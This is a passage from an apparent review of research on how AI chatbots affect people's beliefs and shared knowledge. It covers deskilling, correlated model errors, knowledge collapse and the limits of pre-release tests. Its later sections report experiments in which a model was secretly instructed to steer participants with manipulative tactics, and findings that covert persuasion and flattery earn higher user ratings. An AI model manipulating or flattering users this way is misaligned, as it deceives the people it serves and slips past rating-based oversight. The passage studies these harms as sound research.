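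Displacement is also the most likely way for attachment to damage beliefs. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on a measure of reliance, which covered wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. The gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Someone who has talked a problem through with a chatbot may feel that she has dealt with it and never mention it to her sister, who would have known the other people involved, remembered the same quarrel from last year and perhaps told her that she was wrong. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user who spiralled into a false belief had the chatbot as their only source, and attachment could move a real person closer to that position.

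The trial doesn't show that this happened. It didn't measure whether people consulted friends less, and their social health did not change. But the trial involved only ten minutes each weekday for a month, and nobody has run such a trial on people who talk to a companion for hours every night.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is a more direct result. Talking to a friendly model for a month made people more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious, not just the model they had talked to. A single conversation had no such effect. Because people were randomly assigned to more or less friendly models, this looks like a process harm, as the sycophantic advice did.

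### Writing, calculators and search engines

Most of these fears have a long history. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objected that writing would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Later generations worried about calculators and then search engines. The critics were often right that people would lose a skill. Few people today can recite an epic or work out a square root by hand. But people put the effort they saved into other things, and hardly anyone would give up writing to regain a better memory. *AI as Part of Self* accepts this history and describes such aids as having always been part of human intelligence.

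One argument is that earlier tools took over particular functions, such as storage or calculation, and left people to interpret the result, whereas generative AI also weighs the evidence, compares the options and recommends one. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the move from search engines to chatbots makes evaluation optional. They call the condition this creates "epistemia", which gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

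The reply overstates a real difference. People delegated evaluation to doctors, priests and newspaper editors long before AI. A chatbot can also make evaluation easier if the user asks for the best objections to its answer.

Reliability may be a better way to distinguish a chatbot from a calculator. People can safely forget long division because calculators almost never make mistakes, so nobody needs the skill to catch them. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, people who come to rely on it lose a skill they still need for the other 5%. On this view, the harm from dependence depends largely on whether AI becomes reliable enough in each field before people there lose the ability to check it. It could well do so in medicine or tax law. It is less clear what reliability would mean on questions of politics or how to live, where there is no set of correct answers to check against and much of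 the point is to judge for oneself.

The two sides make different predictions. If AI is like the calculator, its users should get worse at the tasks they hand over, but judge answers as well as before or better, and recover the lost skills with a little practice. If AI erodes the ability to judge answers, its users should get worse at spotting errors, even on subjects they never ask it about, and recover slowly.

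A trial could test this by assigning people to use a chatbot, a search engine or neither for their work over a year, then giving everyone documents with planted errors to review unaided, and testing them again some months later. Without the search-engine group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of looking things up. The studies so far all fall well short of this design. The study of Turkish pupils compared AI with textbooks, Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, and polyp-detection software leaves the doctor to decide what to do about each spot it marks.

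### Designs that preserve skill

GPT Tutor is the best-supported design, because a randomised trial compared it directly with a chatbot that gave answers. Its advantage fits the finding that the engineers who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked for finished code. In both cases, people still have to produce the solution themselves, so they get the practice they would lose by delegating.

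Prompts that make people stop and think are less dependable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts with people using AI for writing tasks. Those whose prompt concerned assumptions evaluated the AI's response least accurately, and people with a more open-minded style of thinking also did worse. Perhaps people who look for doubtful assumptions also find them in sound answers, in which case the prompt replaces overreliance with underreliance.

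Feedback worked better in the experiments by Shaw and Nave, where people who learned at once whether they had been right rejected twice as much wrong advice. Outside a laboratory, people usually get no such feedback or get it months later, for example from the tax office. Workplaces could provide it by inserting known errors into AI output and then telling staff which ones they missed. They could also schedule regular work without AI, as the Norwegian trial did for other reasons, though nobody has tested whether this maintains skills.

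The obvious way to reduce attachment is to make the chatbot less friendly. The trial's results are encouraging because the friendly versions were no more helpful and had lost most of their advantage in appeal by the twentieth session. A company that judged by first impressions would therefore overestimate how much appeal it would lose by making its chatbot less friendly. But it could also make the chatbot too cold. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

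Chatbots that give hints suit a classroom partly because a teacher can take away the version that gives answers. An adult with a deadline chooses her own chatbot, and hints would slow her down today to preserve a skill she may not need for years.

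## How individual effects spread to shared knowledge

Giving up some skill to save time may be a good choice for an individual. But societies find and correct mistakes partly because many people think about the same question separately. If they all ask the same chatbot, or several chatbots that make the same mistakes, societies become worse at this, even when each person is as well informed as before.

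### Why shared errors do not cancel

In the earlier example of Condorcet's jury theorem, 1,000 voters who were each right 60% of the time almost never produced a wrong majority, because their errors were independent. Suppose each voter instead follows an adviser who is also right 60% of the time. If every voter has a different adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, the majority is still almost never wrong. If all the voters share one adviser, their votes are identical and the majority is wrong 40% of the time.

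The loss doesn't require everyone to share an adviser. In the table below, some voters share one and the rest still have their own.

| Voters who share one adviser | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | Less than once in a billion votes |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 300 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

The jump comes when about 167 people, a sixth of the voters, share an adviser. When that adviser is wrong, only the other 833 people can cast correct votes, and 60% of them is about 500, half the total. The threshold rises if the independent advisers are more accurate. If they were right 80% of the time, it would be about 375 people.

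This situation is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal version, in which each decision-maker has good reason to adopt the same scoring rule, but the group can end up worse off than with noisier, independent evaluators.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

Competition between AI companies is less of a safeguard when their chatbots make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when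 they came from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how alike models are, because some wrong answers appeal to almost everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will agree more than chance predicts if they merely find the same questions hard. This is a fair objection to the claim that models are unusually alike, and people might cluster on the same wrong answers too. The objection matters less for error correction, because a shared mistake goes unnoticed whatever caused it.

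Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even though the firms picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, that figure would be 0.3%.

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as good as that of

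n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes them worth 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

Using different models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this measure exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A fairer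 test would compare the models' correlation with that of human forecasters on the same questions.

### Writing and ideas

Homogenisation occurs when many people's ideas, wording or beliefs converge on a narrower range. The title of an early experimental paper by Doshi and Hauser (2024) states the basic finding: *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result from an early analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

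*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. Potential customers preferred GPT-4's ideas on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to rank in the top 10%. But the AI's ideas were more similar to each other. The researchers then reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found lower diversity in all three, by amounts ranging from small to very large.

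Those studies mostly compare people with models, but people ordinarily edit what a model gives them. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could use an AI assistant as they liked. The assistant's complete drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories opened with "I woke up". After people revised them, the texts were nearly as varied as those by people without AI, though still more alike on most measures.

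Jo and Raghavan also promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. They kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. This suggests that experiments that don't reward originality overstate how much AI makes the work of, say, novelists more uniform. The result is less reassuring about emails and reports, which nobody rewards for originality. People with more experience of AI relied on it more heavily and produced more uniform work, so familiarity with AI may not make writing more varied.

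*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the boldest claim about homogenisation. In its best-known example, the paper reports that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, gave answers that formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time, but there was no second cluster of similar size. The remaining answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many other things. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers.

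Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. The paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to be less alike. They found that even when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs passed the paper's threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody in this dispute has yet tested whether a comparable group of people, asked for a metaphor about time, would also tend to choose a river.

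*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that the danger of uniform output is its effect on the range of information people can easily reach. The paper accepts that uniformity is not a problem in itself. A shortage of metaphors, for example, does not misinform anyone. But if a few models determine which aspects of a subject come up, they also influence what the public thinks is important.

Writing with AI can change the writer's opinions too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a question, and their own views shifted. A slant in a popular writing assistant would push all its users the same way, whereas friends and colleagues influence each other's writing in different directions.

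### The loop between people and models

Shared errors can also feed back into the models when people repeat AI answers in articles and forum posts that developers later use as training data. Web search shortens this loop, because a chatbot can find a page that a model wrote last week and treat it as evidence.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a version of the loop that AI-text detectors would miss. A journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article in his own words using its list. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

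*Model collapse* is the best-studied consequence of the loop. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on their own output and found that they degenerated and lost the rarest material. *Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* illustrates the mechanism with a bell curve. The simulation draws a sample from the curve, calculates the sample's mean and standard deviation, draws the next sample from a curve with those values, and repeats. With samples of 100, the standard deviation typically falls by about 40% over 100 rounds, because each sample is a slightly imperfect copy and the errors accumulate. The same page dismisses the original experiment as highly artificial, since developers don't train models exclusively on the previous model's output.

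Model collapse is a decline in the quality of a model. Developers might prevent it by keeping enough human text in the training data, but people could still come to consult fewer sources and hold fewer views. Two theoretical models describe how that might happen.

#### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they consider worth looking for. In his model, a curve with a large middle and long tails stands for everything there is to know. The middle is common knowledge and the tails are rare ideas. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from an AI that covers only the middle, or do neither. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge, and each new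 draw earns

payoff = old distance from the truth − new distance from the truth

where the distance between public knowledge and the true curve runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each person's payoff also depends on a personal multiplier. A neglected idea therefore pays well, and people gradually learn from recent rounds which kind of draw is worth more. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge to be all there is.

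When the AI was no cheaper than a full search, public knowledge ended up 0.09 from the truth. The distance rose to 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. People in the model know the prices and choose sensibly, but each person's use of the discounted AI slightly distorts what everyone else knows, and they have no reason to take that into account.

The result depends on how much the AI leaves out. Peterson's default AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. An AI that omitted only ideas beyond two standard deviations did very little damage. Without new generations, the loss did not spread beyond the tails the AI had left out. Faster learning about the value of neglected ideas also offset much of the discount. The model gives good reason to think that easier access to information can leave a society knowing less,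 but its numbers are not forecasts.

#### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether the loop could entrench a false belief. In its model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, which the AI bases on people's estimates. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own measurements twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns this overconfidence from them and passes it back.

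Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. A trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong value. With 100 people and one AI, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cause this.

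The low threshold depends on the assumption that the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI averages it instead, each person's weight is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. They leave out forces that would work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and whatever the AI can learn without people. In the theorem, "wrong" means any value other than the exact truth, so the error could be trivial.

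In a simulation of how the process might look with real opinions, 100 copies of a small language model held views on four contested topics and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. The group converged near one extreme on every topic. But the copies were instructed to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about people.

Qiu and colleagues take their real-world evidence from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and two families of OpenAI models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version replaced an older one. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six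 measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but chance could explain four of those results. What people ask a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Yang and colleagues state in the abstract of their review that feedback loops already drive homogenisation. WildChat supports that claim only weakly, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage.

### Fewer public answers

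The clearest trend outside the laboratory is a fall in human contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted (cited in Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*). Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people seem to read and write fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

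A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot instead of asking on Stack Overflow loses nothing herself, but her question and its answer don't stay online for everyone else, including the developers of later models. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where it still exists but outsiders can't see or use it. Unless somebody publishes it, the public loses about as much as if it no longer existed.

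Acemoglu and colleagues build a model of the process. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. A doctor who puzzles over a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. An AI that gives her a good answer about the patient removes her reason to puzzle, and the small contribution to medicine disappears with it. In a simplified version by Kallel and El Louadi, general knowledge changes like this:

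next year's knowledge = (1 − d) × this year's knowledge + c × human effort

Here *d* is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year, and *c* is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds. If *d* is 5% and people halve their effort, knowledge eventually falls by half, but it takes nearly 14 years to get halfway to the new level. After two years it has fallen by only 5%, so a survey soon after the change would find almost no decline.

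Acemoglu and colleagues add a feedback effect in which effort becomes less rewarding as general knowledge declines. If people cut their effort sharply and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Greater accuracy therefore helps up to a certain level, but beyond that level it does harm in the long run. They propose limiting the accuracy of such advice, which Kallel and El Louadi consider politically infeasible.

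The most pessimistic result depends on assuming that only people add to general knowledge. That is already false in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins. When they changed the model so that AI also generates some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge could still shrink but no longer disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi also note that the model's results depend heavily on how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has measured. They add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems whose solutions benefit everyone.

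### Cheap content and doubt about real evidence

While people contribute less to some public sources, AI adds to others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recently published US news articles. That figure measures quantity, and an AI-written report of a football match may be accurate. The volume is still a problem because checking a claim takes human time, while producing one now takes almost no effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result an "epistemic flood".

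Convincing fakes also make genuine evidence less persuasive. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister takes bribes and, if he does, a 20% chance that a genuine recording of it will surface. If convincing fakes target one minister in 1,000, guilty or not, seeing a recording should raise her estimate to 96%. If they target one in ten, the same recording should raise it only to 24%. Her reasoning is correct in both cases, but in the second a guilty minister can dismiss a genuine recording by saying it is fake.

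Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that societies could come to believe convincing fabrications or to believe nothing, and that people with something to hide benefit from both. He calls the extra work of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax" on courts, newsrooms and businesses. Fabrications have already deceived people. In early 2024, for example, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with senior colleagues, whom fraudsters had fabricated from public recordings. But Ferrara does not measure how much trust in genuine recordings has fallen, so the broader loss of trust remains a plausible conjecture.

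### Minority views, corrections and other sources

However, chatbots can also give people access to more views than they had before, if they ask. Someone in a small town can ask for the best argument for an unpopular position, or for an account of a religion that none of her neighbours practise, and get a decent answer in seconds. What people get without asking is narrower. Peterson had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. Italian came up 508 times. Sign languages came up once, although about 72 million people use them, slightly more than speak Italian. The models were early and weak, but the example shows how default answers can leave out something that a direct question would bring up.

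A shared adviser can also spread corrections. If a developer fixes an error in a popular chatbot, millions of people get the right answer the next day, whereas a thousand separate advisers would each have to learn it. The conversations in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories would have the same advantage of scale. But people would still be relying on the same source, so the benefit depends on somebody outside the system noticing the error.

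People still use other sources, and the forecasters on Metaculus provide some evidence that this protects them. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected if people were learning the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were far more accurate. The forecasters also seem to have shared the models' biases before ChatGPT existed, presumably because models are trained on human writing.

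Other sources help only if they are independent. A reader who checks a chatbot's answer against a news article has gained nothing if the journalist got it from the same chatbot. People also need to be able to reject an AI's answer, an ability they risk losing as they come to depend on it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of people who learn from an AI that in turn learns from them. Access to the AI left the population no better off in the long run, because copying is only useful while someone is still learning directly. The problem disappeared when people who had copied a bad answer could override the AI and work it out again.

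### More varied outputs

Several simple methods make a model's ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues got close to human diversity by having the model reason in steps, giving it different personas or constraints, or combining ideas from several companies' models. Newer models also produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. When asked for 1,000 ideas instead of 100, the AI covered almost as wide a range as people had, except for a few areas it rarely reached. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which contradicts the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers would have to retrain their models.

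Combining several companies' models is less promising for factual questions. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best models tend to make the same mistakes, so a user who gets the same answer from three of them should be only slightly more confident than after the first. Variety alone wouldn't help either, since adding random errors would make the answers more diverse but less accurate.

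Models that differ in what they have learned may help more in the long run. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then retrained them for ten rounds on the output of the whole group. The single model predicted real Wikipedia text best at first, because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four did best on average over the ten rounds. Adding 10% of the original text in each round slowed the decline, and having several models was still an advantage. These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and the experiment measured how well they predicted text, so it bears on model collapse more directly than on what people believe. A company might not choose diversity, because the benefit comes only after several rounds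 in which its models are worse.

The remaining proposals try to protect the shared body of human writing. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) simulated a shared online archive and found that stricter checks on new material prevented most of the harmful loops. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare, whereas more accurate personal advice sometimes lowers it. One way to pool knowledge would be to let programmers publish a problem they had solved with a chatbot, once someone had checked that the solution worked.

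## Why tests before release miss these harms

Ideally, developers would find these harms before anyone used the model. They usually look for them with an automated evaluation. Testers give the model a fixed list of prompts, a program or a second model marks each answer, and the marks add up to a score. The developer can release the model if the score clears a threshold set in advance. For example, TruthfulQA, one of six test sets that Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP*, has 790 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. A developer might require true answers to 90% of them.

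This method suits many acute hazards because the dangerous thing is in the output. If a model won't give instructions for making a nerve agent, however testers phrase the request, nobody can get them from it. An epistemic harm happens in the person who reads the output. For the simplest kind, a false belief, it is a difference between two rates:

harm = person's error rate with the model − person's error rate without it

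Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines correctly 90% of the time, and people believe whatever it tells them. People who used to rely on a forum that was right 70% of the time now make a third as many mistakes, while those who used to ring a pharmacist who was right 98% of the time make five times as many. The chatbot's test score is 90% for both groups. Real users also reject some correct answers and misread others, so even the first term in the formula differs from the model's error rate.

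Most tests also end after one question or one short conversation. A one-session test would have missed the change in beliefs about AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues found after a month. An average over separate answers also can't reveal a harm that consists of many people getting the same answer. A model that is wrong 10% of the time gets the same score whether, without it, its users would have all made the same mistakes or many different ones.

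### Accurate answers and satisfied users

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that data-protection authorities and AI companies tend to treat accuracy as the main measure of a model's reliability. But a model can mislead people without making a false statement. For an experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) invented a technology fund that might gain 25% or more in a good year and lose 25% or more in a bad one. A chatbot that mentioned only the good year could mislead investors, and a fact-check would find no false statement.

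An answer can steer people without being inaccurate, through what it emphasises, the order in which it presents things and how briefly it treats the other side. Li and colleagues call this the "not inaccurate" blind spot. They describe user reports of ChatGPT recommending a nutrition programme, with a working link, in a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, but every detail of the recommendation could have been correct. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points.

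Li and colleagues also argue that greater accuracy can do more harm, because people check a reliable model less. This is possible, but only under certain conditions. The errors that get through are:

uncaught errors = error rate × share of answers the user doesn't check

Testing a model alone doesn't measure how often users check its answers, and a developer needs to know this to tell whether a more accurate version will reduce the errors users miss. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, and users respond by checking 20% of its answers instead of 80%. Uncaught errors then rise from 0.4% to 0.8% of answers. But halving the error rate can only backfire for people who were checking more than half of the answers to begin with. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people followed wrong advice 80% of the time, so most of them would probably have gained from a more accurate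 chatbot.

User ratings can also miss these harms because they record how a conversation felt to someone who may not be able to see what was wrong with it. A person who has been successfully manipulated feels well advised. People who tried the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew had liked it, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher.

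Covert persuasion can also get higher ratings than open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from their covert campaign and generated a second reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. They scored both replies with a public reward model, as a stand-in for what users like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. A developer that chose between the two persuaders by predicted ratings would therefore pick the covert one, although that one was also less persuasive.

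### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with human participants. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and it had a secret goal of moving them in a particular direction. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

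The policy experiments were about a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked faster but had more side effects. Everyone then faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences, one of which involved giving up or risking part of a small bonus.

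The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, based on counts that Akbulut and colleagues report. "Changed sides" covers only people who started opposed to the goal. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or in favour, and counts those who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
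| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: would donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: would see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
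| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: would see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: would buy a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the AI did detectably better than the cards on every policy measure except donations and every finance measure except seeing an adviser. In health, only the manipulative version beat the cards, and only at getting people to change sides. The version with just a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

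Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of this ranking comes from the cards used for comparison. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their view, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Before comparing with the cards, the manipulative AI strengthened more views in health than in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on those topics.

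The differences between countries were large. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in fewer than half. In policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen their view but more likely to take the actions on offer. These comparisons pool people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so they don't show where the AI had the most influence. However, the outcomes do vary by country, which is a good reason not to rely on British and American participants alone.

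No group in the experiments talked to a model set up to be balanced, so the experiments compare one-sided conversations with one-sided cards. Some of the effect must be ordinary persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

### Propensity and efficacy

The main finding concerns the relation between how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much people change as a result (efficacy). To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

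The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. But the outcomes in policy were nearly the same. 49% of opponents changed sides when the model had been told to manipulate, compared with 46% when it had only a goal. This difference could be due to chance, but each group had only about 500 people on this measure, so the true difference could be as large as about 9 points.

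In the health conversations, 55% of participants changed sides with the manipulative version, compared with 41% with the version given just a goal. This is weaker evidence that tactics work than it looks, because the researchers didn't count tactics in these conversations. Also, only the version given just a goal was told not to deceive.

Results also varied by tactic: appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way, because a model might appeal to fear when someone isn't being persuaded.

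The counts are uncertain. The language model used to find tactics correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set made up largely of borderline ones. Experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.05 with ordinary people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A propensity score therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as manipulation.

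Participants' ratings gave little indication of which version had been told to manipulate. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, that version scored 4.24 in policy, against 4.25 for the other, and it scored higher in finance (4.06 against 3.90) and health (3.16 against 2.71). In policy, participants rated it slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). Developers might therefore learn more by asking users whether an answer was balanced than by asking whether it was helpful.

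### How many people a test needs

A developer that wants to measure effects on people has to decide how many to recruit. Suppose it compares two equal groups, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (in a two-sided test) and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations, then

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

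The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect a tenth the size requires a hundred times as many people. Detecting the effect of the open conversation in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues (0.36) takes about 121 people per group. Detecting the effect of the covert campaign (0.034) takes about 13,600 per group.

If the developer ran the smaller study, it would get a significant result about 6% of the time for a model that was covertly persuading people and 5% of the time for a model that had no effect. Passing this test would therefore be almost no evidence that a model wasn't covertly persuading people.

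Measuring people beforehand reduces the number. Most of the variation in people's final answers was there before the experiment began. Someone who has always liked the idea of a basic income will probably still like it afterwards, whichever chatbot she used. If researchers know her earlier answer, they can subtract the part of her final answer that it predicts. Where earlier measurements explain a share R² of the variation,

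people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tests whether disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose weakens its effect, assumes in its planning that a first measurement explains 45% of the variation. That would cut the number of people needed per group from 13,600 to about 7,500. Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 0.018, whereas comparing raw averages in groups of the same size would have given about 0.040. This suggests that what they knew about participants in advance explained nearly 80% of the variation, in which case about 2,800 people per group would be enough. They had roughly 1,150 in the covert group and 1,400 in the comparison group, which helps to explain why their result was so close to the limit of detection.

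Trials need even more people when a harm affects only a few users. If a chatbot shifts one user in ten by 0.36 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.036 standard deviations, and a trial without earlier measurements needs about 12,100 people per group. A trial limited to the vulnerable tenth would need only 121 per group, but researchers would have to know who those people were.

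A large company could afford such a trial. At $4 a week each, for example, paying 5,600 participants for eight weeks would cost about $180,000. Time is the greater obstacle. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues took twelve weeks, whereas OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and the flattering April update less than two months apart.

### What public benchmarks cover

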